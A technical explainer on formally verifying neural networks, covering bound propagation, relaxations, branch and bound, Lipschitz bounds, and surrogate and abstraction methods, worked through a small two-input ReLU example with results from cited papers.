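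Removing the minus signs makes the bound loose. An output of 4 would need a = 2 and b = 2 at once, but a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. Raising x₂ raises a and lowers b by the same amount, and the intervals omit this relation. The possible pairs (a, b) form a diamond with half the area of the square that the intervals allow.

### The triangle relaxation

Linear functions can preserve the connection between a and b. The obstacle is the bend in ReLU at zero, which a relaxation covers with a simpler shape. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Such a neuron is called unstable, because it can be on or off. The triangle relaxation replaces its output with any value that satisfies three inequalities:

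- ReLU(a) ≥ 0
- ReLU(a) ≥ a
- ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The third is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. A neuron that is always on or always off is already linear, so it needs no relaxation.

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is a/2 + 1 for the first and b/2 + 1 for the second. Therefore

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

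The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3, still above 2.6. The relaxation reaches 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but running the network on this input gives y = 2, so the input is a false alarm.

### Working backwards through the layers

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, extend this calculation to deep networks. They start at the output and replace each neuron in the last hidden layer with a linear bound, which gives a linear function of the previous layer. They repeat this step until only the inputs remain. The largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find by setting each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative.

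The sign of each term inside the network also determines which bound it needs. If the output were ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), an upper bound on it would need an upper bound on ReLU(a) and a lower bound on ReLU(b). The triangle has two lower edges, but backward methods use a single line, αb, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 0 the bound is a/2 + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum. With α = 1 it is a/2 + 1 − b, which can reach 3. Every α in this range gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes it looser. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method α-CROWN therefore adjusts the α of every neuron by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

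These methods take more computation than intervals because each triangle requires the bounds l and u for its neuron. The tightest versions run a separate backward calculation for each bound, and a practical network can have millions of neurons. Errors also build up, since loose bounds in early layers make the triangles in later layers larger.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Other methods carry a geometric shape forward through the network. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons can share coefficients, which lets a zonotope represent dependencies between their values. In the example, e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = x₂, so a = e₁ + e₂ and b = e₁ − e₂.

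A zonotope cannot represent a triangle, so the method covers each unstable ReLU with a parallelogram. Here ReLU(a) lies between a/2 and a/2 + 1, which the method writes as a/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2 with a new coefficient e₃. The second neuron gets a new coefficient e₄ in the same way. The sum is

y = 1 + e₁ + e₃/2 + e₄/2,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches the triangle's, but the lower bound is an impossible −1 because the parallelogram extends below zero.

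Star sets remove this extra area by adding linear inequalities on the coefficients. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues add one coefficient and three inequalities for each unstable neuron, which reproduces the full triangle. This gives a range of 0 to 3 for the example. However, finding a neuron's range now requires solving linear programs instead of computing simple sums.

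| Method | Bounds on y | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | The range of each neuron | One pass through the network |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | Linear connections between neurons | A new coefficient per unstable neuron |
| Backward linear bounds | 0 to 3 (with α = 0) | Linear connections, with an adjustable lower line | Backward passes for the hidden neurons |
| Approximate star set | 0 to 3 | Linear connections and the whole triangle | Linear programs for the hidden neurons |
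| Exact answer | 0 to 2 | Everything | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons |

Tran and colleagues also built an exact version, which splits the star in two at each unstable neuron instead of relaxing the neuron. On the ACAS Xu networks, the exact version was on average 19 times faster than *Reluplex* using several processor cores, and the approximate version was 118 times faster using one. The approximate version also proved many properties for which the bounds from zonotopes and DeepPoly were too loose, though Tran and colleagues used their own versions of those two methods.

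### From "unknown" to "safe"

Cutting the input region into parts makes the bounds tighter. In a smaller part, l and u are closer together, so the triangles shrink, and some neurons become always on or always off. Cutting the example's square at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 gives four quarters:

| Quarter | First neuron | Second neuron | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | on | −1 ≤ b ≤ 1 | a + (b + 1)/2 | 2.5 |
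| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 | on | (a + 1)/2 + b | 2.5 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 | off | (a + 1)/2 | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | off | −1 ≤ b ≤ 1 | (b + 1)/2 | 1 |

In the first row, for example, a + (b + 1)/2 equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. The bound on every quarter is below 2.6, and together the quarters cover the whole square, so the verdict changes from "unknown" to "safe". Intervals would still give a bound of 3 on the first two quarters, and would reach 2.5 only if the square were split into sixteen smaller squares.

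Branch and bound automates this process. It splits only the parts whose bounds are too loose, and stops once it has proved every part or found a counterexample. If it first cuts the square at x₁ = 0, the left half gets a bound of 4/3 and needs no more splitting. The right half gets 8/3, about 2.67, which is just too high, so the algorithm cuts it at x₂ = 0. Both pieces then get a bound of 2.5, which completes the proof with three parts in total.

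A property needs more splitting the closer it is to being false. With squares of side s, the worst linear bound in the example is 2 + s/2. Small enough squares can therefore prove any limit above 2, but they can't prove that y is at most 2. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving every input's range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, and 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs.

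### Splitting neurons

For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on the state of an unstable neuron instead. One subproblem assumes the neuron is on and the other assumes it is off, so neither needs to relax it. In the example, if the first neuron is off, y is at most b/2 + 1, which is at most 2. If it is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on the second neuron as well. With both on, y = 2x₁, and with only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂. All three cases have a maximum of 2, so neuron splitting proves the exact limit, which input splitting couldn't do.

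The verifier also has to use the condition that defines each case. When both neurons are on, for example, the lower bound on y is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2 over the whole square. But the network can't output −2. Both neurons are on only when a and b are at least zero, which rules out negative x₁. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that β-CROWN adds such conditions to the backward calculation with adjustable multipliers.

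Because a and b are at least zero in this case, y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁a − β₂b for any nonnegative multipliers β₁ and β₂. Setting both multipliers to 1 makes the right-hand side 2x₁ − 2x₁ = 0, the correct minimum. The competition winner α,β-CROWN is named after these multipliers and the adjustable slopes α.

Once a verifier has split every unstable neuron, only linear cases remain, and it can solve each one exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, even though the bounding method it uses is incomplete. However, n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

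The order in which a verifier checks subproblems matters when a property is false. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first check the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how far the bound falls short and how many splits came before. On 690 problems with small image classifiers, their method was up to 80 times faster than existing approaches. The gains were largest for violated properties, because proving a true property requires finishing every subproblem regardless of order.

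A verifier can also discard inputs that its bounds have already cleared. In the example, y ≤ x₁ + 2, so the output can reach 2.6 only if x₁ ≥ 0.6. There, a and b both lie between −0.4 and 2, and the linear bound falls to 2.8/1.2, or about 2.33. This is below 2.6, which proves the property without any splitting. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) builds this kind of clipping into branch and bound.

### The single-neuron barrier

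Splitting takes a lot of computation, so researchers in the late 2010s tried to improve the relaxation itself. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many existing methods were versions of one scheme, which relaxes each neuron separately as a function of its own weighted sum. For ReLU, the triangle is the tightest convex shape of this kind. No method within the scheme can give tighter bounds than linear programs that use the full triangle for every neuron, and in the two-input example even those programs give a bound of 3.

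Salman and colleagues then computed this best case by solving linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for handwritten digits and networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the share of test images that the network gets wrong with or without a small change, and the last two columns give the share that the method could not prove safe.

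| Training | Largest change per pixel | Attack succeeds | True share, from an exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Faster linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had an hour per image and often ran out of time on the first two networks, so their results are given as ranges. It still proved many images safe that the best relaxation could not. For the network trained on adversarial examples, at least 27% of all test images were safe but could not be proved so by the best relaxation. Perfecting the triangle method left only about ten percentage points fewer images unproved than the faster bounds did. For the network trained for tight bounds, few safe images went unproved.

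### Past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that treat a neuron as a function of its weighted sum alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it with a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but uses the neuron's individual inputs. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without splitting.

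Multi-neuron relaxations instead bound several neurons together. In the example, bounding each neuron with its own triangle gives ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2. Taking into account which pairs (a, b) can occur lowers the constant from 2 to 1, so the bound on y becomes x₁ + 1, which is again at most 2.

Such relaxations can't fully replace splitting. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that they remain incomplete even if they treat all the neurons in a layer jointly and optimally. In the paper's example, the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂ can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1, but the relaxation includes the midpoint, where the expression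 equals 0, so its lower bound is at most 0. For other networks the error can be arbitrarily large. Splitting the input region into suitable pieces restores completeness, as does adding certain extra neurons that leave the network's function unchanged.

Computing time is the more immediate limit. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compared three ways of computing the initial bounds in the verifier Marabou. They tested it on 344 robustness questions about small digit classifiers, allowing almost four hours for each. Marabou answered 202 questions with DeepPoly bounds. With multi-neuron bounds for nearly all neurons, it answered only 94, because those bounds took so long to compute. It answered 301 when multi-neuron bounds were used for just two or three carefully chosen neurons at a time. On one type of network, however, it answered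 all 36 questions with multi-neuron bounds for nearly all neurons and 29 with the selective method.

Another approach learns extra constraints, called cutting planes, during branch and bound. Suppose the verifier has proved that the network is safe whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. If z₁ and z₃ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", this means z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, a linear constraint that is valid everywhere else in the search. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) presents BICCOS, a method that collects these constraints. A raw constraint is often useless in the tree it came from, because the remaining branches already satisfy it. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons that were unnecessary for the proof, which makes the constraint stronger. It also briefly searches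 several trees, so that constraints found in one can help in the others.

The gains are moderate. On a set of CIFAR-100 image problems, BICCOS proved 125 properties and β-CROWN proved 119; the upper limit was 168. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of images proved safe rose from 47.5% to 54.5%, with an upper limit of 65%. α,β-CROWN includes BICCOS, and Marabou learns similar constraints in a different way, according to *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

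Improvements have been much larger for round input regions, which limit the total Euclidean distance from the original image, than for box-shaped ones, which limit the change in each pixel. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for 3,072 inputs. Chiu and colleagues avoid much of this loss of precision by requiring the first layer's weighted sums to come from a single input inside the ball. For one digit classifier, their method proved 90.5% of images safe in about 4 seconds each, and 96.5% with branch and bound. BICCOS proved 3.5%, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 98.5%. On a harder CIFAR-10 classifier, their method with branch and bound proved 49%, compared with 13.5% for BICCOS and an upper limit of 63.5%.

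### Training networks that are easy to bound

The tightness of the bounds depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, there is a network that computes it and that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Developers who can still change the network may therefore gain more by training it for tight bounds than by improving the verifier.

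The usual approach puts interval propagation inside the training loop. For each training image, the software computes intervals for all the scores, then takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. Training adjusts the weights to improve this worst case. Large weights that cancel each other out, like those on x₂ in the example, widen the intervals, so this training discourages them.

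Surprisingly, training with tighter relaxations tends to give worse results than training with intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth training objective that is harder to optimise. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) also notes that tighter relaxations don't necessarily help training. A tight verifier is still useful after training, and Melis and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for the final proofs.

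Their own method first trains a "teacher" network to resist attacks, without considering whether that resistance can be proved. It then trains a "student" network of the same design to match the teacher's answers on attacked images while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. The table compares the two.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's answers both correct and proved robust |
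|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Melis and colleagues put the teachers' proved share at about zero, because the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teachers could still be hard to attack. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 72.4% of images for the teacher and 68.4% for the student. The student was slightly less robust against known attacks, but its robustness was proved on most of the images where the attacks failed.

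Accuracy falls by almost nothing for digits and by nearly 20 percentage points for CIFAR-10 with the larger changes. Developers can adjust the balance by changing the weight that training gives to the interval bounds. In tests on TinyImageNet, lowering this weight steadily raised ordinary accuracy. It also raised the share of images the verifier could prove at first, but below a certain weight the verifier could prove far fewer.

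## Combining simulation runs with sensitivity bounds

A single run shows what a network does at one input. If we can also prove a limit on how much the output changes near that input, the run covers a small neighbourhood, and finitely many neighbourhoods can cover the whole input region. The algorithm in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) divides the region into box-shaped cells, runs the network at the centre of each cell, and bounds how far the output can move from that result within the cell. A cell of radius δ contains every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of the centre's, so it is 2δ wide.

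### Maximum sensitivity, layer by layer

The maximum sensitivity of a network at a given input is the largest change in any output when no input number changes by more than δ. The algorithm bounds it one layer at a time:

1. For each neuron, it computes the weighted sum a at the centre and the range a ± δs, where s is the sum of the neuron's weights with all minus signs removed.
2. It applies the activation function to a and to both ends of the range. The neuron's deviation is the larger of the two distances from the centre's value.
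3. It takes the largest deviation in the layer, ε. In the next layer, ε replaces δ, and the outputs at the centre become the new inputs.

After the last layer, ε limits how far the output can move within the cell. Checking the ends of the range is enough because the activation function never decreases as its input grows. This is true of ReLU and of smooth functions such as tanh, so the method isn't restricted to ReLU networks.

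The two-input network from the previous section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 2, and the property to prove is that y stays below 2.6. A single cell has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), where y is 0. Both weighted sums range from −2 to 2, so ε is 2 after the hidden layer. The output adds two values that can each change by 2, so the bounds on y are −4 and 4. Four cells of radius 0.5 lower the upper bound to 3. Sixteen cells of radius 0.25 lower it to 2.5, which proves the property.

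Xiang and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as the smallest valid ε, but their layer-by-layer calculation usually gives a larger number. In the single-cell case, y differs from its value at the centre by at most 2, but the calculation gives 4.

The bounds are loose partly because the algorithm uses the same ε for every neuron in a layer. In the cell of radius 0.25 around (0.25, 0.75), the second neuron is always off, so its deviation is 0. The algorithm assigns it the first neuron's deviation of 0.5, which raises the bound on y to 2, while plain interval propagation gives 1.5, the true maximum in that cell. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which calls the method MaxSens, explains that sharing one ε saves memory. It also shows that the tightest version of the calculation gives the same bounds for each cell as interval propagation. In that version, the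 run at the centre adds nothing to the proof, though it can still reveal a violation.

The error also grows with depth, since each layer can multiply the radius by its largest value of s. If that value is 3 in each of six layers, a radius of 0.05 can grow to about 36.

### Three verdicts

The algorithm first checks the simulation runs. It returns "unsafe" if the output at some cell's centre is forbidden and that centre lies inside the input region, since cells at the edge can extend beyond the region. If no run violates the property, the algorithm combines the output bounds of all the cells. It returns "safe" if the combined bounds contain no forbidden output and "uncertain" otherwise.

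Both definite verdicts are sound. An "unsafe" verdict comes with a counterexample, and a "safe" verdict is reliable because the cells cover every input in the region and the bounds cover every output from each cell.

Using smaller cells can change the result from "uncertain" to "safe". In one small test, Xiang and colleagues got "uncertain" with 15 cells of radius 0.1 and "safe" with 60 cells of radius 0.05. But as with the splitting in the previous section, no finite grid can prove the exact limit of 2 in the two-input example, because the upper bound is 2 + 2δ. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) therefore describes the method as sound but not complete.

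### The robotic arm

Xiang and colleagues' main test case is a network that predicts the position (x, y) of the end of a robotic arm from the angles of its two joints. It has one hidden layer of five tanh neurons. They trained it on angles between 75° and 105°, where the arm normally works, but the safety property requires the predicted position to stay within −14 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 17 for all angles between 60° and 120°.

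At a cell radius of 0.05 radians (about 3°), the verdict was "uncertain". Xiang and colleagues then ran the network on 5,000 random inputs and found no violation. This suggested the bounds were too loose, but it didn't rule out violations at untested inputs. At a radius of 0.02, the combined bounds fitted inside the permitted area and the verdict became "safe".

Covering the region with cells of that radius takes 27 along each side, or 729 in total. With the bounds, 729 runs were therefore enough for a proof, which 5,000 runs without bounds had not provided. The proof covers only the network's predictions. In the outer part of the region, where the network had no training data, a prediction can be inside the permitted area and still give the wrong position for the arm.

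### Using simulations to decide where to split

A uniform grid spends as much work on harmless parts of the region as on critical ones. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, use simulations to avoid this:

1. Run the network on a number of inputs, and record the smallest box that contains all their outputs.
2. Compute interval bounds for the whole input region as a single cell.
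3. If a cell's bounds lie inside the recorded box, keep them and leave the cell alone. Otherwise, cut the cell in half and compute bounds for both halves.
4. Stop when the cells reach a chosen minimum width, and combine the bounds of all the cells.

The rule in step 3 works because the goal is a tight overall range for each output. The network does produce the simulated outputs, so the range must be at least as wide as the recorded box. Splitting a cell whose bounds are already inside the box can't make the range narrower.

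Suppose that the runs of the two-input network produced outputs from 0 to 1.9. In the quarter where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, the interval bounds on y are 0 and 1, which lie within that range, so this quarter needs no more splitting. Where both inputs are positive, the bounds are 0 and 3, so the algorithm keeps splitting there, and the smallest cells end up near x₁ = 1, where y is largest. If the runs had reached only 0.9, the algorithm would have split the first quarter too. A poor sample wastes time but cannot cause a false "safe" verdict, because the simulations only direct the splitting, and the final range always comes from interval bounds that cover every cell.

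On the robotic arm, with 1,000 guiding runs and a minimum width of 0.01, the results were:

| Method | Intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 16,384 | 4.43 s |
| Simulation-guided splitting | 397 | 0.14 s |

Both methods produced the same range, with x between −12.03 and 1.12 and y between 2.84 and 14.89, which is well inside the permitted area. The guided method needed about a fortieth as many intervals. The reduction would be much smaller for someone who wanted only a safety verdict, because the 2017 grid had already proved the property with about 729 cells. To get a verdict, one can compare each cell's bounds with the forbidden outputs and split only where they overlap, much as branch and bound does. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* reports that the developers of MaxSens later built a version that adapts the cells to the property in this way. Guided splitting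 is more useful when the range matters, for example when the network's outputs control a machine and so affect the network's next inputs.

### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

Cells of radius 0.05 are 0.1 wide, so ten of them fit along a side of length 1, and a box with n such sides needs 10ⁿ cells. (The general formula in the 2017 paper is 1/(2δ), rounded up, to the power n. The paper applies it to a box from −1 to 1, but the sides of that box have length 2, so it needs 20ⁿ cells at this radius.)

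In their fastest test, Xiang and colleagues processed 1,600 cells in 0.251 seconds, or about 6,400 per second, for a network with five hidden neurons. The table shows how long a full grid would take at that speed, though a larger network would take longer.

| Inputs | Cells of radius 0.05 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.02 seconds |
| 5, as in ACAS Xu | 100,000 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 18 days |
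| 30, as in the sentence classifiers | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁸ years |

The cells are independent, so they can be checked in parallel, but a thousand machines can handle only three more input variables in the same time. Guided splitting can skip many cells, but it still has to divide the critical part of the region finely along every input that affects the result. Using larger cells instead would require tighter bounds on how fast the output can change.

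### Proven Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant for a region is a number L such that the outputs for any two inputs in the region differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. If distance means the largest change in any input number, the smallest valid L for a single output is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the region. With a valid L, one run at the centre of a cell proves that the output throughout the cell stays within Lδ of its value at the centre, where δ is the largest distance from the centre to any point in the cell.

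In the two-input example, the smallest valid L is 2. The run at (0, 0) gives y = 0, so y is at most 2 over the whole square. This single run proves the exact maximum, which the grid of cells could only approach. Finding L is difficult. A simple method is to multiply the largest values of s from each layer, which gives L = 2 × 2 = 4 in this example and a bound on y of 4.

For deep networks, this product can be too large to be useful. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested a network with five inputs and 30 layers, using Euclidean distance. The product was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the size of the gradient at the centre of the region was 0.0015. Their method also works through the layers in order, but it uses the range of each neuron within the region to limit how steep its activation function can be there. As the region shrank, the proven bound fell by many orders of magnitude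 and came close to the size of the gradient at the centre, which is a lower bound on any valid L.

However, the most accurate version of the method reached the sharp drop only at a radius of 1/25. Covering a five-dimensional box with sides of length 1 takes about 17 million cubes that each fit inside a ball of that radius. Local bounds are therefore more practical for checking inputs near a single point than for covering a large region. On a digit classifier trained to have small gradients, the safe distances that Xu and Sivaranjani proved around test images were on average six times as large as those from the simple product.

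Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute the smallest valid L with a mixed-integer program. This can take exponential time, but they used the exact values to measure the errors of faster methods. The table shows average results for networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and for similarly small networks trained on synthetic data.

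| Method | Kind of result | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient among random samples | At most the true L | −42% | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| Mixed-integer program | Exact | 0 | 0 | 69 s |
| Linear relaxation of that program | Proven upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.2 s |
| Bound propagation (FastLip) | Proven upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
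| Product over the layers | Proven upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

### Why an estimated constant is not enough

CLEVER estimates L by sampling. Weng, Zhang and colleagues designed it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) to measure robustness without relying on any particular attack, and it can handle large image classifiers. It computes the gradient at many random points near an image and records the largest in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maxima of quantities that have an upper limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of L.

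The estimate then gives a safe distance around the image. Suppose that the correct label leads another label by 3 points and that L for this lead is 20. The safe distance with respect to that other label is then 3/20 = 0.15, because the lead can't disappear unless some pixel changes by at least that much. If L is valid only within some distance of the image, the safe distance can't be larger than that.

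Overestimating L makes the safe distance smaller than necessary but still correct, while underestimating it can make the check accept changes that may alter the label. The best proven bound for the digit networks is 39% too high, and an error of that size gives a safe distance of 0.108. CLEVER's average estimate for the same networks is 37% too low, which would give 0.238. Sampling can miss the steepest part of a network, just as a search can miss a violation. In the two-input example, the gradient is zero in a quarter of the square. If every sample fell there, the estimate would be L = 0 and the network would appear to be constant.

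Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, sums up the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example adds a staircase function that rounds each input to one of many levels, with a short, steep ramp between levels. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except on the ramps. If the ramps fill a millionth of the range of a single input, 1,000 random samples have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting one. When the samples miss the ramps, CLEVER rates a fragile network as extremely robust. Rounding on a computer can also flatten the gradient by accident, with no warning to the user.

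CLEVER can be quite accurate on ordinary networks. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), its estimates averaged about 1% below those of a method with proven results. But during one network's training, CLEVER's estimate jumped to about 127 at one point and was below 4 at all the others. Only the proven method could show that the jump was an error and not a real change in the network.

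Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor doesn't restore the guarantee, because nobody knows how large the factor must be for a given network. Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L for every ReLU network, even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. An estimated L can still help decide where to search or which cells to split first, since mistakes there only make the check take longer.

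### How NNV orders its steps

NNV, the verification tool from Vanderbilt University, also combines simulation with proofs, but it keeps them in separate steps. Taylor Johnson, a co-author of both robotic-arm papers, is one of its developers. Kaulen and colleagues give the order it used in the 2025 competition:

1. **Simulate.** NNV runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. A forbidden output settles the question as "violated".
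2. **Relax.** If it finds none, NNV computes a fast, loose over-approximation with star sets. If this contains no forbidden output, the verdict is "safe".
3. **Refine.** If the loose set is inconclusive, NNV computes a tighter over-approximation, with zonotopes as a preliminary filter.
4. **Analyse exactly.** Where possible, NNV finally computes the exact reachable set, which can establish either verdict. It continues until it has an answer or runs out of time.

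NNV runs the steps that need less computation first and attempts exact analysis only on problems those steps do not resolve. Unlike SobolBox, NNV does not treat a failed search as evidence of safety in this sequence.

Ladner and colleagues report that NNV may begin its proof attempt with any of the over-approximations or with the exact method, depending on the size of the network and its input. They also note that the exact analysis can construct the complete set of counterexamples when a property is false, which shows a developer how much of the input region is unsafe. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical mode, with only probabilistic guarantees, for problems where none of these proofs is practical.

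## Checking a simpler model in place of the network

If exact tools run out of time on a network and the bounds proven for it are too loose, a developer can build a simpler surrogate that behaves much like the network and verify the property on the surrogate. Applying the result to the network requires a separate proof, because the surrogate is a different function.

Let f be the network and g the surrogate, each with a single output. If |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the region D, and g never exceeds M on D, then f never exceeds M + ε on D. For example, if the surrogate's output is at most 2.3 and the error is proven to be at most 0.2, then the network's output is at most 2.5, which proves that it stays within a limit of 2.6.

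Measuring the same error at 10,000 random inputs doesn't prove that limit. Suppose the two functions differ by 0.4 on 1/100,000 of the region and by at most 0.2 elsewhere. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains no input from the part where they differ by 0.4. If g is 2.3 there, f can reach 2.7, and the check has missed a violation.

A violation in the surrogate is easier to check, because running the network on the same input shows whether the violation is real.

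*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) uses the transfer condition in the opposite direction, with the network standing in for a conventional controller it was trained to imitate. A mixed-integer program computes the network's largest error over the whole region exactly. If this error is below a threshold, the system remains stable and within its limits under the network's control too.

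### Merging neurons

A smaller network needs no separate error bound if its output is never below the original's, because any upper limit on its output then also holds for the original. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes how to build such a network by merging neurons within a layer.

Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. The inputs x₁ and x₂ come from earlier ReLUs and lie between 0 and 1. We can merge the two neurons into one that takes the larger of the two weights on each input and the sum of their outgoing weights, so the new output is 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂). Because x₁ and x₂ are never negative, 3x₁ − x₂ is at least as large as x₁ − 2x₂, so merging never lowers the output. It raises the maximum from 4 to 6.

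In a deep network, raising one neuron's value can lower the output, because later weights may be negative. The method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies and divides the outgoing connections among them. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value moves the output in only one direction. Together, the copies compute exactly what the original neuron did. The method then merges only copies of the same type, taking the smaller incoming weights where a lower value raises the output. If it merges as many as it can, at most four neurons remain in each hidden layer.

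A network this small is often too coarse. In the example, the algorithm proves a limit of 7 at once, but a limit of 5 produces a false counterexample at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the merged network gives 6 and the original gives 4. The algorithm then picks a neuron whose weights and value on the false counterexample changed a lot in the merge, splits it off from its merged group, and tries again. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives a small example in which the original network outputs −6, the merged network outputs 6, and one split lowers the merged network's output to 1.

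Enough splits restore the original network, so the algorithm always finishes if the underlying verifier does. With an exact verifier, the whole procedure is exact and misses no violations. It can waste time, though, because each false alarm requires another verification run.

Elboher and colleagues added merging to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per question. Each network has 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, and the copying step raises this to about 1,200. The median times below cover only questions that Marabou solved both with and without merging.

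| Questions | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, alone | Median time, with merging | Average final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on the networks' advisories | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s | 385 neurons |
| 900 on robustness to small input changes | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s | 104 neurons |

Merging helped on the harder questions even though the final networks were larger on average than the originals. On the robustness questions, it was usually hundreds of times faster but solved 88 fewer. Merging as far as possible at the start almost always worked better than stopping early, despite the extra rounds of splitting. Other methods have since been faster.

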